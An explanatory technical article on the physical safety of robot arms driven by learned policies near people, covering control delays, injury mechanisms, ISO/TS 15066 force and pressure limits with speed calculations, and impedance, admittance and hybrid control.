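# Safety of learned robot manipulation near people: force control, collisions, spills and dropped objects

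## How a learned policy moves a robot arm, and how it can hurt someone

A robot arm is a chain of motor-driven joints that carries an end effector, which may be a gripper, a hand or a tool. On a conventional production line, an engineer fixes the arm's movements in advance. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in classical automation, engineers design the workplace and the robot together so that nothing unexpected happens on the line. A learned policy replaces the fixed path with a neural network that turns observations, mainly camera images, into movements. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing out its behaviour. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this kind that also takes a written instruction. Learned policies now drive arms on fixed bases, arms on wheels and humanoid robots, and they can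 work in places that nobody has arranged for them, where people tend to be present.

A robot arm that clears cups from a table where people sit may fail to remove the cups, and it may hurt someone, but either can happen without the other.

### From the instruction to the motor

*π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a VLA of about five billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. When someone tells the arm to clear the table, a separate high-level policy or a human coach first turns the job into a subtask such as "pick up the white cup". The VLA takes in that text, the positions of the joints and up to four camera views, each with up to six frames of history. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. Each chunk has 50 position targets, which cover one second of motion. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before a new chunk replaces the rest,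 so the VLA produces a new chunk two or three times a second.

Each target then goes to a simple controller, which compares it with where the joint actually is and computes

torque = K_p × (position error) + K_d × (velocity error)

where K_p and K_d are fixed numbers, the gains. In their survey of robot learning, Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put this joint loop at up to 1,000 updates a second, with a faster loop beneath it that regulates the motor current. So a position goes in at the top and a force comes out at the bottom, and the policy neither observes the conversion nor represents it in its output. If a forearm blocks the joint while the targets move on, the position error grows and the motor pushes harder, until something yields or a limit trips. Nothing in the formula separates contact that the task needs from contact with a person. Impedance control, which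 makes the arm behave like a spring and damper around its target, is one way to soften this.

Robots differ much more in how fast their control layers run than in how those layers are arranged. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), a policy issues 25 actions a second to a small industrial arm whose controller runs 125 times a second, so software splits each action into five sub-steps. The humanoid maker Figure uses three layers. Its *Helix* has a vision-language model running seven to nine times a second above a policy that issues 200 actions a second, and *Introducing Helix 02* adds a bottom layer that sends 1,000 actuator commands a second. That bottom layer is also a neural network, so engineers have to test how it responds to an obstacle because they cannot calculate the response from a formula.

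Policies output targets in chunks because large networks are too slow to compute each one separately. *π0* (2024), which describes an earlier Physical Intelligence model, reports that one pass with three camera images takes 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, while a joint controller typically needs a target every 20 milliseconds or less. The robot therefore works through the old chunk while the network computes the next one. If the old chunk runs out first, the system in *Pixel* (2026) holds its current target until a new chunk arrives.

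The policy responds to anything new only after a delay. With π0.7's settings, if a guest reaches across just after the cameras have supplied an image, 0.3 to 0.5 seconds pass before the next computation starts. That computation may take up to 0.24 seconds more, the longest delay simulated in training. A hand moving at one metre a second covers 54 to 74 centimetres in that time, roughly the width of a café table. Until the computation finishes, only the joint controller responds, and it keeps to the old targets.

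Common benchmarks barely measure this delay. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness test built on the LIBERO suite of simulated tasks, notes that objects in LIBERO do not move on their own, so no action can come too late. In LIBERO, an eight-action chunk lasts 0.4 seconds at 20 actions a second and 1.6 seconds at five. Nobody reaches across the scene either, so a policy can score very well with a reaction time that would be dangerous at a table with people at it.

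### What training covers and what it leaves out

Most of these policies begin with behaviour cloning. A person steers the arm through the task many times while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the network to maximise the average of log π(action | observation, instruction) over the data, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible in the situations where they were recorded. This objective has no term for force or for distance to a person, so a two-centimetre error counts the same whether it is towards bare wood or someone's fingers.

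A familiar weakness of learning from demonstrations is that they cover only the states a competent demonstrator gets into. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a misaligned grasp. At the table, the gripper might close a little off-centre and tilt the cup. Few demonstrations contain images of a tilted cup, so the next action is less accurate and the cup tilts further. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift, and calls the growing departure from the demonstrator's path compounding error. Because each action in a run determines the next observation, a low error on recorded data guarantees little about how the run will go.

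Changes in the setting similarly reduce a policy's success rate. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six policies that succeed in 96.5 to 98.1% of familiar simulated tasks, and one of them dropped to 38% when the robot changed. For an arm trained at an empty laboratory bench, a person's sleeve on the table is also a change in the setting.

Training on broader data helps up to a point. Ai and colleagues also train on failed episodes and on the robot's own earlier runs, with labels for speed, overall quality and mistakes. At run time they ask the policy for top quality, no mistakes and a run length at the 15th percentile for the task, which is faster than most of the examples. They give missed grasps and wrong subtasks as examples of mistakes, but none of the labels they list records how close the arm came to a person or how hard it pressed. The survey *Safe Learning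 for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists the scarcity of good data on failures and near misses in contact as one reason VLA safety lags. Such data is hard to collect near people because it would be unethical to record large numbers of demonstrations in which an arm almost hits someone.

### The ways people get hurt

The simplest way a robot arm can injure someone is by hitting them, for example by striking a forearm as it reaches for a cup. This happens either because the policy based its movement targets on the last camera image and the person has since moved, or because training never taught it to take account of people in its path. Engineers call the collision transient contact if the body part is free to recoil. How much it hurts depends on the arm's speed, its moving mass and the body part it hits. When seated people lean forward, their faces come down to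 the height at which the gripper travels.

Clamping can hurt someone at much lower speeds. The gripper may come down on a cup with a finger in between, or the robot's forearm may pin a hand against the table edge. In both cases, the policy has sent a target beyond the trapped body part, and the controller keeps driving the arm toward that target. Because the body part cannot move away, the contact is quasi-static, and the force lasts as long as the position error does. Just freezing the arm may not help, because a stiff arm keeps pressing toward a target it has not reached.

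A sharp or hot object in the gripper makes a light touch dangerous. An arm clearing cups and a knife from a table might carry the knife blade outwards by the shortest route, past someone's cheek. This counts as success for a policy that has learned only to move tableware. If the blade touches the person, the contact force may be no greater than with a spoon, but the edge concentrates it on a tiny area. For heat, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, scores the distance to a heated region against a minimum safe radius. When the arm is carrying a hot teapot, that region moves with it and can reach a person who has stayed still.

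A robot arm drops things when its grasp is weak or off-centre, when it lets go at the wrong height, or when it moves something that was holding another object up. In *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another simulated benchmark, a policy moves a coffee can as instructed and the bottle resting on it falls. In another example, an orange bounces or rolls off its plate because the policy releases it from too high. The same kind of error with stacked cups would break some of them if they fell on an empty floor, but could injure someone if they fell on a lap or a crawling child.

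A robot arm can spill a liquid without dropping the container. The policy may tilt a half-full cup, start or stop too abruptly, or knock a neighbouring cup on the way, often because the demonstrations used empty cups. A person can also cause a spill by walking into the robot. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) describes how, on 14 November 2026, a boy in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, looked back while walking and ran into a serving robot loaded with hot soup, which spilled on his arm and caused second-degree burns. The robot was a wheeled server without an arm, and the report mentions no learned policy, but the same mechanism applies to a learned arm carrying hot liquid. A bump that might have left no more than a bruise caused a burn because of what the robot was carrying. The boy's guardian argued for covers and for carrying hot dishes lower down, and both measures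 work regardless of the software.

Finally, the arm can break a cup by squeezing it too hard or by setting one cup down on another. Cameras are a poor guide here. Shan, Zhou and colleagues note in *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey of touch and force sensing, that the object may be hidden from view during contact and that the outcome can depend on how large the force becomes. Broken glass remains a hazard after the run, and a guest who tries to help by picking up the shards may be cut even if the arm has stopped entirely.

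### Failing at the task and harming a person

Machine safety gives fixed meanings to words that everyday speech mixes up. Harm is injury or damage to health. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the hot tea or the arm's moving elbow. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the risk of a burn falls to almost nothing when the guests leave the room, even though the tea is still as hot. Failure here means that the robot did not do its task, for example because the cup did not end up where the robot was instructed to put it.

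Lyu and colleagues classify outcomes by whether the robot completes the task and whether it does so safely, which gives four combinations. An arm clearing a cup from a table might succeed without touching anyone, or succeed but strike someone's wrist on the way. It might also stop short, leaving the cup on the table and everyone unhurt, or drop the cup into someone's lap, failing the task and injuring the person. In these simulations, the weaker models failed more dangerously.

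Luo and colleagues call cases like the struck wrist "unsafe success". Most benchmarks miss them because they score a run by its end state, such as whether the cup is in the tray. In one successful run in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), the contact force spiked and fell again within one control step, which the final scene would not show. Objects can also slide or topple after the task is done, so *SafeStage* keeps its simulation going for five seconds after success to catch them. *HARP-Bench* (2026), which places moving human figures around a simulated robot, counts any collision with them as a failure, but even so, the policy with the most successes did not have the fewest collisions.

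Counting only injuries or violations misleads in the opposite direction. An arm that never moves violates no limits, so Luo and colleagues read the violation rate together with the success rate. A run can also be risky without harming anyone. An arm that repeatedly passes close to a guest's ear is riskier than one that goes around the guest, even if it causes no harm. To capture this kind of risk, Lyu and colleagues add up the time a policy spends inside a warning margin around each limit.

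### What "safe" can mean

Engineers also need to choose what to limit, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues describes several complementary kinds of limit. Force limits can cover the size of a force, how fast it rises and its impulse (force added up over time), and they may differ by region or by phase of the task. A controller can also track and cap the energy the arm puts into its surroundings, which helps prevent forces growing out of control when signals arrive late. Motion limits apply to joint position, speed and torque, ideally with a proof that an arm that starts within the permitted set of states stays there. The survey also includes statistical bounds on risk, and human-centred standards that cover pressure on the body, distance from it, predictability, comfort and trust.

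No single safety limit covers every hazard. Limits on force and energy address blows and clamping, but an arm can stay within both and still spill tea on someone. Limiting tilt or acceleration helps prevent the spill but doesn't protect a trapped finger. A speed that is acceptable with an empty gripper may be far too high when the gripper holds a knife, so choosing the right limit depends on the perception system recognising the object.

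Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish semantic safety, whether the model picks a sensible and harmless plan, from physical contact safety, whether the executed contact stays within limits on force, impulse, speed and region. A VLA may correctly leave a guest's unfinished drink alone but press on the guest's hand while reaching past the cup. In their assessment, current VLAs help choose the plan, but safe contact still depends on the control layers underneath.

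## How much contact force a person can bear

The control layers can keep a contact safe only if engineers have given them a limit. For industrial robots that may touch people, the limits mostly come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It lists a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body. Engineers use these for power and force limiting, which lets a robot touch people in a shared workspace as long as force and pressure stay below the limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO copied the values unchanged into its 2025 standard for robot installations.

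### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, commissioned by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. According to DGUV, the researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. They used an algometer, which presses a probe against the body with steadily rising force, at 29 points from the forehead to the calf. A film on the probe recorded the pressure. The researchers noted each person's pain threshold at each point, which is the lowest pressure the person felt as painful.

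Thresholds varied widely between people, so the committee had to choose one value from each distribution. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet with the same limits, says the committee chose the third quartile. Three quarters of the subjects had a threshold at or below that value, so most of them would already have felt the beginning of pain at the pressure limit.

The force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications by DGUV's research institute, IFA. It looked for the force at which people begin to suffer injuries too slight for even the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rank injuries. DGUV considers the limits conservative, but Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, point out that nobody had verified them in experiments on people.

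Both sets of limits apply to quasi-static contact, such as clamping. For transient contact, ISO/TS 15066 doubles them everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face, for which it gives no higher value. The factor of two also comes from published experiments, which found that people tolerate at least twice as much in a brief blow as in sustained pressure, and usually more, so DGUV regards two as cautious. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits for the back of the hand as 280 newtons in the first half second of an impact and 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, after that.

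Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg ran volunteer tests to replace the provisional numbers. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe about 29,000 results. For clamping, the researchers used the same type of algometer as in Mainz, with a switch that made the probe recoil as soon as the subject signalled pain. For impacts, they swung a pendulum of roughly 6 or 16 kilograms against the body part, a little faster each time, until the subject said "stop". The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not tense their muscles before a blow. The researchers used a foam pad 30 millimetres across to measure force thresholds and a small aluminium block with rounded edges to measure pressure thresholds.

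The table lists the current limits for quasi-static contact beside the forces at which pain began in Magdeburg, again at the third quartile. It gives pressure limits as ranges for regions with several test points. The last two columns are needed to calculate speeds. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces them from the specification.

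| Body region | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Force limit (N) | Pain onset, Behrens and Pliske (N) | Spring constant (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | 70–100 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | 50 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 50–60 (partly estimated) | 50 | 1.2 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 70–100 | 35 | 40 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 60–90 | 25 | 40 |
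| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 70–100 | 30 | 3 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 90–110 | 40 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 130–190 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 160–170 | 50 | 75 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 150 | 60 | 75 |

Measurements support the old force limits for the hands and lower legs, but on the trunk and upper arms, pain began at roughly a third to two thirds of the permitted force. Doubling the force limits for transient contact is reasonable for the hand but too generous for much of the trunk. The measured ratio of impact to clamping force thresholds was 1.8 to 2.8 on the hand, but only 1.2 on the breastbone and 1.3 on the abdomen.

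### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force in a collision peaks very quickly, so engineers limit the arm's speed beforehand. The calculation in ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass, m_R, is the part of the robot's inertia involved in the collision, and the other, m_H, is the corresponding mass of the body part. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the soft tissue.

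A spring compressed by a force F stores the energy

E = F²/2k

If F is the force limit, E is the most energy the tissue may take up. Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which conservation of momentum puts at m_R v/(m_R + m_H). At that instant the force is at its peak. The kinetic energy that has gone into the spring is the difference between the energy before contact and the energy of the two masses moving together, which works out as

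½μv², where μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. Setting ½μv² equal to F²/2k gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F/√(μk)

When an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a hand that is free to recoil, the reduced mass is 0.57 kilograms. The hand has a transient force limit of 280 newtons and a spring constant of 75,000 newtons per metre, so the arm's maximum speed is v = 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.4 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit, but its reduced mass of 8 kilograms and spring constant of 25,000 newtons per metre give a speed limit of about 0.6 metres per second. The arm has to move at less than half the speed, even though the chest may absorb three times as much energy as the hand (1.6 joules against 0.5), because the light hand gets knocked out of the way while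 the chest stays where it is and absorbs far more of the arm's energy.

Doubling a robot arm's effective mass from 10 to 20 kilograms lowers its speed limit for contact with a free hand by only about one per cent, but lowers the limit for contact with the chest from 0.63 to 0.48 metres per second.

A hand resting on a table can't recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full 10 kilograms. With the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed drops to 0.16 metres per second. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives the same figure for a KUKA arm and 0.13 for a heavier Universal Robots arm. If the 10-kilogram arm struck the resting hand at 1.4 metres per second, the model predicts a force of nearly 1,200 newtons. People sitting at a table rest their hands on it much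 of the time, so the speed limit for a resting hand is the relevant one for an arm that clears cups.

ISO/TS 15066 does not make clear which limit applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the standard defines transient contact in one place by the freedom to recoil, and in another by both that freedom and short duration. If a robot arm hits a resting hand and retreats at once, the contact is brief even though the hand could not recoil. An integrator, the person or company responsible for the whole installation, could therefore justify either limit.

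Kirschner and colleagues tested the competing readings of the formula on four commercial arms. Using the mass of a free hand, the formula allowed speeds of about 1.25 to 1.3 metres per second. They skipped those tests because they expected forces above the 500 newtons their instrument could bear. Using an infinite hand mass, the formula allowed 0.28 to 0.40 metres per second for a limit of 280 newtons, but a Techman arm still produced 427 newtons near the centre of its workspace and 292 newtons further out. For the back, they report that the formula mostly overestimated the force.

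Using a more accurate mass for the robot did not fix the prediction. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, but the effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. For an arm from Franka Emika, the rule gives 5.5 kilograms and a calculation from the arm's dynamics gives 2.9. The lower mass permits a higher speed, and at that speed the arm hit with 413 newtons instead of 280. Kirschner and colleagues attribute the remaining error to factors the formula leaves out, such as how sensitively the arm detects contact and how far it travels while braking. They advise engineers to work from maps of forces measured at different speeds and positions. I think the formula is still useful for showing which variables matter, but these results show that it can't prove a particular arm is safe near a resting hand.

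### Why the object in the gripper matters

A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so the pressure limit is stricter for small areas. On the back of the non-dominant hand, the quasi-static limits are 140 newtons and 190 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 140 newtons reaches both limits when the contact area is 0.74 square centimetres. If the area is smaller, a robot arm can exceed the pressure limit while staying within the force limit.

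Suppose the arm is carrying a fork, and a prong with a tip of one square millimetre touches the hand. A force of 5 newtons, less than four per cent of the 140-newton force limit, produces an average pressure of 500 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the pressure limit. A controller that checks only the force limit would not react.

The pressure limit does not apply to very sharp objects. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt shapes and calls for avoiding sharp contact altogether. At a robot safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked whether an application is acceptable when a force-limited robot handles a knife, as reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. The answer has to depend on whether the blade is kept away from people, because no useful force limit would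 make the contact harmless.

The force limit matters again when the contact area is large. A padded forearm may produce almost no measurable pressure on the skin, but DGUV warns that it can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over. Zanella and colleagues read the table's force limits as assuming a contact area of at most one square centimetre, so that doubling the area would permit twice the force and twice the speed. But according to DGUV's account of how the limits were set, the forces were derived separately from the pressures and apply whatever the contact area. An integrator who scaled them up for a padded arm would remove the protection they are meant to give.

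On a production line, the integrator knows every workpiece and can round its edges, pad the gripper or point sharp corners away from the operator. An arm with a learned policy may pick up whatever is on the table, so its speed and path may have to be safe even when it holds the most dangerous object within reach.

### Measuring force and pressure

Because calculation is unreliable, engineers drive the robot into an instrument that imitates the body. DGUV's design has a spring as stiff as the body region being tested, a damping pad 7 to 21 millimetres thick, and sensors for force and pressure. The instrument samples at least 1,000 times a second, and a filter removes frequencies above 100 hertz. For clamping, engineers compare the lasting force with the quasi-static limit and any initial spike with the transient limit. The installation fails the test if either force or pressure exceeds its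 limit. ISO has since published a separate document on such tests, *Robotics* (2023), which covers how to design and calibrate the instrument and how to take the measurements.

DGUV asks testers to fix the instrument in place, even when the test represents a bump in free space, so that the results are repeatable. But a fixed instrument cannot recoil, so it behaves more like a trapped hand than a free one. An arm moving at 1.4 metres per second, the speed the formula allows for a free hand, would fail such a test by a wide margin.

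Two of DGUV's rules cause difficulties for learned policies. One is that engineers may count a limit on force or speed only if it is a safety function, meaning a function whose reliability has been demonstrated. They must switch other limits off for the test or assume the worst case. The arm therefore has to pass at the highest speed its safety functions permit, even if the policy has moved gently in every trial so far.

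The other rule is to repeat measurements when the program changes. DGUV expects a few selected contacts to be enough when the path has been well planned, but a learned policy can take a different path on each run, and retraining may change all of them. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one contact position and one body part, and estimated 5.2 hours for three positions and two body parts. Repeating this after every policy update seems impractical. It is more practical to test the worst case that the safety functions allow, because that case stays the same when the policy changes.

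Behrens and Zimmermann trace the stiffness values of the instruments' springs to the same unverified literature as the force limits. Using the Magdeburg data, they found that tissue typically gives way easily at first and then stiffens, and they fitted two straight lines to the curve instead of one. They also warn that combining new limits with old springs would produce wrong results. However, DGUV found in practice that swapping springs changed the measured force only slightly.

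### Disputes over the limits

A common objection to limits based on pain is that pain is not the same as injury. Kirschner and colleagues argue that pain thresholds do not show how severe the harm would be, which a risk assessment is supposed to consider. Zanella and colleagues reply that pain begins before even mild injury, so a limit based on pain errs on the safe side. The Magdeburg tests give this some support. The researchers repeatedly took healthy adults to the onset of pain, and the insurer did not have to settle any claims in five years.

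I find the reply convincing for limits that match the onset of pain. But it does not cover the force limits for the trunk, which came from injury literature and are well above the forces at which the Magdeburg volunteers felt pain. The pain studies cannot show that a push of 140 newtons on the chest is harmless, though it may well be.

The pressure limits are also in doubt. Behrens and Pliske retested eleven people under the conditions used in Mainz and found much lower thresholds at most points. For the abdomen, the third quartile was 40 newtons per square centimetre instead of 140, and for the chewing muscle it was 30 instead of 110. Eleven people is a small sample compared with the hundred in Mainz, but the forces measured in the two studies differed much less than the pressures. This suggests that the laboratories measured or analysed pressure differently, rather than that the Magdeburg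 subjects were unusually sensitive. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found lower values, with a third quartile of 23 for the chewing muscle and 61 for the forehead, where the current limit is 130.

Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended using their values in future standards. ISO had described its original numbers in the specification as "expected to evolve in future editions", but kept them in the 2025 standard. With the Magdeburg transient limit of 110 newtons for the breastbone, the speed in the chest example would fall from 0.63 to about 0.25 metres per second, though this rough figure still relies on the old spring constant.

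Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that ISO's new class of low-force robots may exert up to 50 newtons, which is a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre when applied over half a square centimetre. They describe this as below the onset of pain anywhere on the body. It is below the Mainz limits, but it exceeds the pain threshold in the Magdeburg results at more than half of the 29 points.

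Another problem is that both laboratories tested only healthy adults of working age. Sensitivity varies widely even within such groups. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, the participant with the least sensitive forehead withstood about twenty times the pressure that the most sensitive did before pain began. Behrens and Pliske found no significant difference between industrial workers and other people, which answers the concern that including metal workers had made the limits too high. Neither study covers children or frail older people, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes places open to the public from its scope. An arm that meets every limit in the table may therefore still be too forceful for some customers in a café.

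DGUV wants workplaces laid out to rule out contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and allows no contact at all with the eyes or larynx. If contact with other parts of the head remains possible, engineers have to minimise it and measure it. By the formula, a 10-kilogram arm could move at only 0.14 metres per second to stay within the face's limit of 65 newtons. Behrens and Pliske tested impacts to the head and found that the forehead, temple and chewing muscle tolerated only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much force in a blow as under steady pressure. This supports the decision not to double the limits for the head.

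The formula can be misleading for the neck. It allows 1.3 metres per second, twice the speed for the chest, because the neck's effective mass is so small. But the physicians advising the Magdeburg study refused to allow tests on the neck muscle, because a blow could disturb nearby nerves and make the subject faint. Neither the formula nor a force limit therefore justifies letting a robot arm move freely near someone's neck.

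Direct evidence on injury would settle more of this question than further pain studies, but it is hard to obtain. Zanella and colleagues note that existing injury thresholds mostly come from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about bruises and small cuts in living people. Pig skin is a partial substitute. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes experiments in which researchers struck pig skin, examined the damage, and worked out which combinations of robot mass, speed and shape cause injury. Others have built those results into robot control. This work addresses the sharp and narrow contacts that pain limits handle worst, but skin samples cannot show what a blow does to an eye or a throat.

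## How a policy's commands become contact forces

Force limits for the human body are in newtons, but most learned policies output positions, including many that sense force. Shan and colleagues reviewed 53 learned systems that use force or touch. Of these, 13 send positions to an ordinary position controller, and another 22 do not state their controller, which usually means that positions go straight to the robot. How hard a position-controlled arm presses on a person therefore depends on what its controller does when the arm cannot reach its target.

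### Stiffness turns distance into force

Neville Hogan described impedance control in 1985 in *Impedance Control: An Approach to Manipulation*, which force-aware policies such as *FR-VLA* (2026) still cite. In its simplest form, the controller makes the end effector push with the force

F = K(x_d − x) + D(ẋ_d − ẋ)

where x_d is the target position, x is the actual position, and the dots mark velocities. K is the stiffness and D is the damping, which resists differences in speed. The controller works out which joint torques produce this force at the gripper, then adds the torques that hold the arm up against gravity. It does not need a force sensor, because the force follows from the position error.

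Suppose a policy sends the gripper to a target 5 centimetres below a tabletop. The arm stops at the surface, so the velocity term is zero. With a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, the arm presses on the table with a force of 0.05 × 800 = 40 newtons. Lowering the stiffness to 160 newtons per metre reduces the force to 8 newtons.

A body part in the way would receive almost the same force as the table. The abdomen is the softest body region ISO lists, but at 10,000 newtons per metre it is more than twelve times as stiff as the controller. The controller's virtual spring therefore takes up most of the 5 centimetres, and the force drops only from 40 to 37 newtons.

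The policy's reaction delay increases the contact force because the target keeps moving while the arm is stuck. An arm might be carrying a cup past a seated guest at 0.25 metres per second when the guest leans into its path, and the back of the chair stops them from moving away. With π0.7's timing, up to 0.74 seconds can pass before new targets arrive. By then the old targets are 18.5 centimetres past the guest's chest. At a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 148 newtons, which is above the 140-newton limit for a clamped chest. At 160 newtons per metre, it presses with about 30 newtons.

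Low controller stiffness barely reduces the peak force of an initial impact. In ISO's spring model, the force of a 10-kilogram arm on a resting hand peaks about 18 milliseconds after contact. At 0.16 metres per second, the permitted speed for that contact, the controller's target position moves less than 3 millimetres in that time. With a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, this adds at most about 2 newtons. Nearly all of the peak force comes from the arm's momentum, so engineers have to limit speed as well as stiffness.

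The force also depends on which part of the arm makes contact, so a stiffness that is safe at the gripper may not be safe at the elbow. In the simplest case, an arm turns about a single joint, and someone blocks it halfway between that joint and the gripper. The joint produces the same torque, but the lever is half as long, so the person feels 80 newtons instead of the 40 they would feel at the gripper.

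A softer arm is also less accurate. Shan and colleagues point out that joint friction, changing loads and the weight of the end effector all pull an impedance-controlled arm away from its target. If the controller does not account for a 400-gram cup of tea in the gripper, the gripper sags by half a centimetre at a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre and by 2.5 centimetres at 160, which is enough to hit the rim of the next cup. Softening the arm to protect people's hands may therefore cause more spills.

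### Position, admittance and hybrid control

A stiff position controller uses the same kind of formula with much higher gains. At 10,000 newtons per metre, it would command 500 newtons for the target 5 centimetres inside the table, if the motors could supply it. Position control is still common because nearly every robot supports it and it places objects precisely. Shan and colleagues think the resulting contact forces may be acceptable for arms with weak motors but are dangerous for industrial arms.

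Admittance control makes a stiff arm yield when pushed. A sensor, usually at the wrist, measures the force, and software calculates how far a spring and damper would move in response, then shifts the arm's position target by that distance. With a simulated stiffness of 800 newtons per metre, a steady push of 40 newtons moves the target back by 5 centimetres. The method works on arms that accept only position commands, and the arm stays precise when nothing touches it.

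Under admittance control, the arm yields only to forces it can measure, which is a weakness near people. A wrist sensor measures only loads that pass through the wrist, so if the robot's forearm pins someone's hand against the table edge, the sensor may read nothing and the arm remains as stiff as the underlying position controller. Sensors in the joints can detect contact anywhere along the arm, but the software needs an accurate model of the arm's weight and motion to distinguish a person's push from the arm's own inertia. Of the 53 systems, 18 have a force sensor at the wrist and 9 have torque sensors in the joints.

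Hybrid force-position control regulates force in some directions and position in the others. Shan and colleagues write it as

u = F(S₂ e_F) + P(S₁ e)

where e_F is the force error and e is the position error. The matrix S₂ selects the directions for the force controller F, and S₁ leaves the rest to the position controller P. An arm wiping a café table could press down with a set 10 newtons while following a fixed path across the surface. An uneven tabletop would then hardly change the pressure.

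However, setting the downward force does not protect people from the sideways motion. If someone's fingers are in the path of the cloth, the arm pushes against them under position control, possibly with high stiffness. Also, once the cloth passes the edge of the table, the measured force drops to zero and the controller lowers the arm to restore contact force, perhaps onto someone's lap. The arm therefore needs a limit on downward travel as well as a force target.

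### What passivity guarantees

Engineers often want a proof that contact with an unknown object will not make the arm unstable. The usual proof rests on passivity, which means that the controlled arm cannot give its surroundings more energy than it had stored at the start. In symbols,

∫ F · v dt ≤ E₀

where F is the force on the surroundings, v is the velocity at the point of contact, and E₀ is the initial stored energy. An impedance controller with a fixed target, fixed stiffness and positive damping meets this condition. Its stored energy is the arm's kinetic energy plus ½K(x_d − x)² in the virtual spring, and damping can only reduce the total. If the object it touches is also passive, vibrations between the two cannot keep growing.

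Passivity limits energy but does not limit force. The arm that presses on a hand with 40 newtons can be passive, since a stationary hand receives no energy from it. The energy stored in the virtual spring can still be a hazard. With a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre and a stretch of 5 centimetres, the spring holds 1 joule. If the arm is pushing a jug that suddenly slides away, that joule could accelerate an undamped 10-kilogram arm to 0.45 metres per second. Damping just strong enough to prevent overshoot would reduce this to about 0.16 metres per second, which is the speed limit for a resting hand.

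A learned policy also breaks the assumptions of the proof. Every new target stretches the virtual spring, which adds energy. Raising the stiffness while the arm is blocked also adds energy. Going from 160 to 800 newtons per metre at a 5-centimetre error adds 0.8 joules, even though nothing has moved. Delays in the force signal can make an admittance controller add energy too. Some controllers therefore keep an energy budget and reject changes that would exceed it. The guarantee then also covers the policy's commands, but engineers still need a separate limit on force.

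### A language model that sets the stiffness

The right stiffness depends on the task. Pushing a heavy box takes more stiffness than wiping a whiteboard, and engineers cannot tune it in advance for every task when a policy accepts open-ended instructions. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA's position outputs unchanged and uses a second model to set the stiffness.

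That model is a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o mini. It receives an overview image, an image from the wrist camera, the instruction and the measured forces. It first classifies the arm as moving freely, approaching an object, in contact or retreating, then outputs a stiffness for each of the three directions in space. The prompt specifies the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact, with less stiffness along the direction of movement than across it.

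The vision-language model updates the stiffness about once a second, the VLA produces an action chunk about three times a second, and the impedance controller runs 1,000 times a second. The controller multiplies the vision-language model's stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, and lowers the factor when the measured force exceeds a threshold. It can reduce a stiffness of 800 newtons per metre to 160, which in the tabletop example cuts the force from 40 newtons to 8.

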